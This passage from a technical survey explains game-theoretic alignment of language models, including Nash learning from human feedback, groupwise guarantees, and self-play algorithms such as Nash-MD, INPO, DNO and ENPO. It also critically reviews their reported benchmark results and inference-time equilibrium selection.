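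Comparisons put an upper limit on the share of people who rank each response first. Those people prefer it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed its lowest win rate. In the example where A beats B and C at 0.55 and B beats C at 0.95, the limits are 55% for A, 45% for B and 5% for C. The true shares are 55%, 45% and zero. A policy that chose responses in proportion to the limits would produce A 52% of the time, B 43% and C 5%.

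Kim and colleagues work out which population shares are compatible with the comparisons and build a policy close to them. This policy satisfies monotonicity and weaker versions of both requirements. A setting moves the policy gradually towards always choosing the Condorcet winner, so the developer has to decide how much proportionality to give up.

Even when the shares are known exactly, a proportional policy can satisfy fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. If 70% of people want one answer and 30% want another, a proportional policy gives a random person the answer they want 58% of the time, compared with 70% if the majority's answer is always given. The minority gets its answer 30% of the time instead of never, while the majority gets its answer 70% of the time instead of always. This may be a fair way to divide up matters of taste, but it is much harder to defend when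 the minority is wrong about a fact.

### Different answers for different groups

The loss of utility comes from giving everyone answers from the same distribution. A pairwise calibrated ensemble avoids this if users can choose between its policies. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead lets one policy depend on information the system has about the user, such as saved settings or custom instructions. If half of users want only A and half want only B, any single mixture of the two has an average utility of 0.5, but a policy that is given each user's type can reach 1.

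NLHF limits distortion for the whole population but not for any group within it. GLHF extends the same limit to every group on a list drawn up in advance. For each group, it compares the policy with the best single mixture of responses for that group's members. Training one policy per group would not work because groups can overlap, and a user in several groups can get only one answer. Training a policy for every combination of memberships could require up to 2^K policies for K groups. GLHF learns one policy for all the groups from one comparison per person. The data it needs grow only with the logarithm of K, though small groups need more data.

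A group that largely agrees gets a stronger guarantee. If nearly all its members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to produce it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1, its ideal value. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, no method can improve on the general limit on distortion.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and used held-out ratings to measure satisfaction. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with NLHF. The groups were known in advance, and there were only four options. GLHF gives no separate guarantee to a minority that is missing from the developer's list or that the system can't recognise from a user's account.

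## Algorithms that approach the equilibrium and how they have performed

Solving a few equations gives the equilibrium of a preference game with three responses. A language model can write far too many responses for that, so training has to approach the equilibrium through repeated updates. The simplest method is self-play, which trains the policy to produce responses preferred over its current ones.

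### Why self-play can go in circles

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. The best reply to a policy that always produces A is to always produce C. The best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so a policy that switches to the best reply at every update cycles through the three responses without converging. Averaged over every three updates, though, it produces each response a third of the time, which is the equilibrium mixture.

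Smaller steps don't solve the problem. A gentler update multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its win rate against the current policy π_t, then rescales the results to add up to 1 (written ∝):

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_t) )

The step size η sets how far the policy moves. In this example, the update carries the policy away from the equilibrium π* unless it starts there. The divergence KL(π* ‖ π_t) changes at each step by

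log Σ_y π_t(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_t) ) − η · P(π* ≻ π_t)

The equilibrium mixture wins half its comparisons with any policy here, so the last term is η/2. The current policy also wins half its comparisons with itself, and the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so the first term is at least η/2. The divergence therefore never shrinks, and the policy spirals outwards.

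The average of all the policies so far approaches the equilibrium if the step size is small enough, which is called average-iterate convergence. But to use this average, a developer would have to keep every past model and pick one at random for each response. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) describes the storage and computation as enormous. Averaging the models' weights isn't a substitute, because it doesn't average the probabilities of their responses. Developers therefore need last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

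### Nash-MD step by step

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues introduced with NLHF, achieves this by changing the opponent. (MD stands for mirror descent, the family of methods that includes the update above.) Each update has two steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy by averaging their log-probabilities: m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Reweight this geometric mixture by each response's win rate against it: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ m_t) ).

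As before, β is the weight of the KL penalty. If π* is now the equilibrium of the game with that penalty, every update satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²

The pull towards the reference policy reduces the divergence by a fraction ηβ, while the finite step adds an error of at most 2η². With a constant step size, the bound never falls below 2η/β. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink the step over time, using η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)), and obtain

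KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / ( β²(T + 1) )

The paper writes τ for β, so the bound appears there as 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty shrinks. For β = 1, it ensures a divergence of at most 0.1 after 79 updates, but for β = 0.05 this takes about 32,000 updates. Because this is an upper bound, actual convergence may be faster.

The earlier example, in which A beats B and C at 0.55 each and B beats C at 0.95, shows what one update does. If the current and reference policies both produce all three responses equally often, so does their mixture. With a step size of 1, the update gives:

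| Response | Win rate against the mixture | Exponential | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.533 | 1.705 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.633 | 1.884 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.333 | 1.396 | 0.28 |

B gains most because C is still common. By the same calculation as for the Borda scores, A starts catching up with B only once C's share in the opponent policy falls below one ninth. With no KL penalty and a constant step size of 1, this happens after the sixth update, and A overtakes B at about the fifteenth. A developer who stopped after ten updates would get a policy that still favours B.

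For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a policy gradient. They draw one response from the policy and one from an approximation of the mixture, then ask a preference model for the probability p that the policy's response is better. The update follows

∇log π(y | x) · ( p − ½ − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] )

If we ignore the penalty, training makes a response that wins with probability 0.9 more likely and one that wins with probability 0.4 less likely. The share of the reference policy in the mixture is now a separate setting. When it is 0, the method is self-play, and when it is 1, the policy trains against a fixed opponent, as in IPO.

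### Methods that return to self-play

Most later methods use the current policy as the opponent and differ in how they turn comparisons into a loss. The guarantees in the table assume exact updates. The classification of SPO, SPPO and optimistic mirror descent follows Cai and colleagues.

| Method | Opponent | What training fits | What converges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current and reference policies | Preference probability as a reward | Last policy, game with penalty |
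| SPO | Current policy | Win rate among fresh samples as a reward | Average policy |
| SPPO | Current policy | Estimated win rate of each response | Average policy |
| Direct Nash optimisation (DNO) | Current policy | Differences in win rate between two responses | Average policy |
| INPO | Current policy | Winner-and-loser pairs, squared loss | Last policy, game with penalty |
| Optimistic mirror descent | Current policy, with a forecast of the next payoff | Win rates corrected by the forecast | Average policy |
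| COMAL | Depends on the method it builds on | A series of games with penalties | Last policy, game without penalty |

Swamy and colleagues introduced SPO (self-play preference optimisation) in 2024, using the symmetry of the game to replace its two players with a single policy that plays itself. Wu and colleagues' SPPO, which has the same full name and dates from the same year, estimates each response's win rate from a batch of samples. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that SPPO's policy degenerates when the preference model is overconfident that one of two responses with the same meaning is better, and corrects the labels for such pairs.

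Rosset and colleagues' DNO, also from 2024, in theory uses soft labels. If one response beats the current policy 80% of the time and another 40%, the target preference between them is σ(0.8 − 0.4), or 0.60. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this target cannot exceed σ(1), or 0.73.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that the practical version works quite differently. The policy writes several responses, and a stronger teacher model adds its own. An AI judge scores them from 0 to 6, and the developer keeps only pairs with a large gap in score. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss, with the current policy as the reference. This turns soft labels back into hard ones and makes the method a form of iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new responses and applies DPO, and the convergence guarantee doesn't apply to it.

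INPO keeps a closer link to the game. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, use the same geometric mixture m_t as Nash-MD to anchor each update, but the opponent is the current policy itself. Their loss on a winner and a loser drawn from that policy is

loss = ( log[ π(y_w) / m_t(y_w) ] − log[ π(y_l) / m_t(y_l) ] − η/2 )²

This loss has the same form as IPO's, with the mixture in place of the reference policy, and like IPO, it avoids estimating win rates. The gap in log-ratios has a finite target, η/2, so each update changes the policy by a limited amount.

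Zhang and colleagues prove that the last policy converges at a rate of 1/T if the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy never exceeds a limit B. The limit matters because long responses can have large log-ratios. With B = 100 and β = 0.05, their bound is 100 times as large as the bound for Nash-MD.

The INPO loss also assumes that each label is drawn at random, so a response with a 51% preference wins 51% of its comparisons. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards General Preference Alignment* that most implementations instead always mark the higher-scoring response as the winner. The policy then plays Kreweras's version of the game, which uses only which response the majority prefers in each comparison.

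Optimistic mirror descent reduces the circling by forecasting how payoffs will change. A common version replaces the win rate in the exponential update with twice the current win rate minus the previous one. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* shows that with this correction, the last policy can converge without a penalty if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per step. Such an equilibrium is unlikely to exist for a language model, which can write many responses that lose to almost everything else.

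Horwitz and colleagues note that the algorithms they discuss are all designed to find the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty, which has a weaker guarantee than the equilibrium without one. COMAL restores the full guarantee by repeatedly solving the game with a penalty and using each solution as the next reference policy, so the influence of the original model fades. *A Meta-Algorithm for Aligning LLMs with General Preferences*, an early version of the COMAL paper, proves convergence to an exact equilibrium and reports that earlier algorithms either diverged or solved a modified game, even in a simple synthetic setting.

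### Good responses that the policy never samples

The convergence proofs mostly assume that the algorithm has access to every win rate. In practice, it can estimate win rates only for responses that some policy produces. Suppose a response D beats all the others, but the reference policy produces it once in a billion samples. Self-play may never find D, even though the equilibrium with β = 0.01 could produce it almost always, since a win rate can raise a response's odds by a factor of up to e^(1/β).

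*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which INPO makes no real progress until it has on the order of e^(1/(4β)) samples, which is about 150 for β = 0.05 but about 72 billion for β = 0.01. Iterative DPO has a similar weakness, so the problem isn't specific to games. An earlier online algorithm by Ye and colleagues avoids the exponential growth, but it must fit a preference model and solve the whole game at every round.

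As a remedy, Nan and colleagues propose ENPO, which adds a loss term and a second policy to self-play. The loss term raises the probability of the policy's own recent responses, which keeps the next policy close to the current one. The second policy, the explorer, searches for responses about which the data so far leave the most uncertainty. ENPO provably avoids the exponential growth, but the number of samples per round grows with the cube of the round number, to on the order of a million by round 100.

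For real models they use a cheaper version, DENPO, with an approximate explorer. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times with each method, on labels from a Skywork reward model. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge:

| Method | Default step size | Step size eight times as large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INPO | 45.8% | 26.8% |
| DENPO | 44.3% | 47.9% |

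The untrained model scored 28.6%, and XPO, an exploratory form of DPO, scored 40.8%. DENPO did no better than INPO at the default step size. Its advantage was stability with larger steps and a weaker penalty. That stability may come as much from the term that holds the policy in place as from the explorer, since the comparison changes both at once.

### Gains from the game, fresh samples and the judge

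Munos and colleagues tested 14 policies on summarising Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best Nash-MD policy, trained against an opponent mixture with a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy, beat the RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons and beat every other policy. They decline to call this a fair comparison with RLHF, because Nash-MD learned from a preference model and RLHF from a reward model, and the two models may differ in quality.

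Comparisons among the game-based policies are more informative, since these shared a preference model and training settings. The self-play policy won 48.9% of the time against the RLHF baseline, while the policy trained against the fixed reference policy won only 14.8%, so training against a changing opponent clearly helped. The benefit of the mixture is less certain, because win rates did not change smoothly with its weight: 59.8% at 0.125, 51.9% at 0.25, 56.1% at 0.375 and 50.1% at 0.5.

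The self-play policy beat the fixed reference 98.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the policy trained only against that reference. This is probably because a policy learns little once it wins nearly every comparison. If so, self-play helps by keeping the comparisons difficult, whether or not preferences contain cycles.

The INPO experiments come closest to separating the method from the source of its labels. Zhang and colleagues started from a supervised version of LLaMA-3-8B and trained for three rounds on fresh responses, with labels from either a Bradley-Terry reward model or a preference model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, whose standard judge and opponent are versions of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-adjusted win rates were:

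| Method | Labels from reward model | Labels from preference model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative DPO | 28.3% | 28.5% |
| SPPO | | 32.8% |
| INPO | 37.6% | 42.6% |

The starting model scored 16.0%. Iterative DPO raised this by about 12 points without a game-theoretic objective, so new responses and labels alone can account for a gain of that size. With reward-model labels, INPO adds another 9.3 points. This extra gain can't come from representing cycles, since the labels contain none, so it must come from other differences between the methods, such as INPO's finite target, its link to the previous policy, or how well each method was tuned. Nan and colleagues also used a single-score reward model, so INPO's lead over XPO can't come from representing cycles either.

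On one benchmark with an AI judge, switching to preference-model labels added 5.0 points for INPO and only 0.2 for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, which also uses an AI judge, the switch added 3.1 points for INPO and 5.4 for iterative DPO. These results are mixed evidence on whether the game makes better use of general preferences. Neither shows that cycles mattered, because a preference model can also help simply by labelling pairs more accurately.

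Tsai and colleagues examined the parts of practical DNO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds, with GPT-4o as teacher, source of labels and final judge. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for DPO on a fixed dataset. In a separate set of runs, the full method scored 43.9%:

| Change to the method | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate |
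| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Teacher answer always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% |

Without the teacher's answers, DNO did no better than DPO on fixed data, although the two runs differed in data and training time. This suggests that much of DNO's lead came from learning from a stronger model's answers, and that fresh samples alone added little. Varying the number of responses per prompt from one to seven also made little difference, changing the length-adjusted score by at most 2.1 points.

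The ablations are weaker evidence than the first column suggests. Each version was trained only once. The raw win rates are nearly equal, so the differences depend on the adjustment for length, and the full method's responses were the longest, averaging 5,324 characters. The run without earlier pairs also started from a different model, although a comparison with a matched run showed a similar drop.

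Changing the source of the labels had a similar effect. When Llama 3.1 70B Instruct provided the labels instead of GPT-4o, the trained model reached 40.1% rather than 45.3%, keeping 62% of the gain. GPT-4o may give better labels, or it may favour a model trained on labels it provided. Tsai and colleagues used only judges from the GPT family and did not test how the method handles preference cycles.

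Hu and colleagues adapted INPO to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Their method, Diff.-NPO, keeps INPO's mixture of the reference and previous policies but replaces its squared loss with DPO's logistic one. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL on the models' own images, and used five automatic scoring models to compare the trained models' images with those from the original models. Averaged over the five scoring models, Diff.-NPO won 72.6% to 78.9% of comparisons on three sets of prompts, and online DPO won 71.1% to 75.8%.

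Both methods trained on fresh images with the same kind of labels, so the difference of 1.5 to 5 points comes from tying the new policy to the previous one. An equal mixture of the previous policy and the original model did best overall, ahead of either alone. But a mixture also weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model, and weakening that penalty in online DPO might have produced some of the same gain.

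These results provide little evidence about general preferences. For each prompt, Hu and colleagues ranked eight images by their average rank across the five scoring models, then labelled the top image as the winner and the bottom one as the loser. An average rank is a Borda score, so the labels contain no cycles. The same five models also scored the trained policies.

### Finding the equilibrium when the model answers

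A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and solve a small game for each prompt. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) draw 64 responses, use a preference model to compare all 2,016 pairs, and calculate the equilibrium among those responses. They then sample one response using the equilibrium's probabilities. Their first method, Best-of-Nash, solves the game exactly. Their second uses optimistic mirror descent, which is faster. For 64 responses, it provably gets within one percentage point of the equilibrium's guarantee in about 900 updates, each of which takes little compute. Past policies are easy to store here because each is a list of 64 probabilities.

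The guarantee for all possible responses is much less useful. It requires more samples than there are possible responses, because the number needed grows as the least likely response becomes rarer.

The experiments include a control that most training studies lack. Hosseini and colleagues used the same responses and the same preference model to pick the response with the highest Borda score, without solving a game. The base model was an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the selected responses against reference answers from each dataset, with 100 prompts per dataset and ties counted as half a win:

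| Dataset | Random response | Highest Borda score | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

Almost all the improvement comes from comparing many responses, and the equilibrium adds only 1 to 3 points. With 100 prompts, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Hosseini and colleagues found that in 73.8% of the sets of 64 responses they checked, the response with the highest Borda score was a Condorcet winner. In those sets, the equilibrium always picks that response, so solving the game could change the choice in at most about a quarter of the sets.

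Another test compared a reward model and a preference model, both trained from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same data. Picking the response with the highest reward won 64.0% of comparisons, while Best-of-Nash with the preference model won 68.0%. The Borda rule came close in the first test, so most of any real difference probably comes from comparing responses directly.

Best-of-Nash, which solves the game for each answer, also beat a small training run. Qwen3-0.6B scored 34.2% before training, 41.5% after fine-tuning with Nash-MD, and 50.5% with Best-of-Nash. However, the fine-tuned model had only one pass through the data, and it answers without any comparisons, while Best-of-Nash needs 64 responses and 2,016 comparisons for each answer.

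### Use by leading laboratories

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) says that dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption makes optimisation more delicate and requires cautious updates. It is unclear whether any leading laboratory uses this approach for its released models. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed Nash-MD, and researchers at Tencent AI Lab worked on INPO, but both papers report research experiments, not the training of a product. Tsai and colleagues found no earlier independent re-implementation of practical DNO and no public code for it.

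A laboratory could also run nearly the same procedure without describing it as a game. For instance, a laboratory using practical DNO would be hard to distinguish from one using ordinary iterative DPO.
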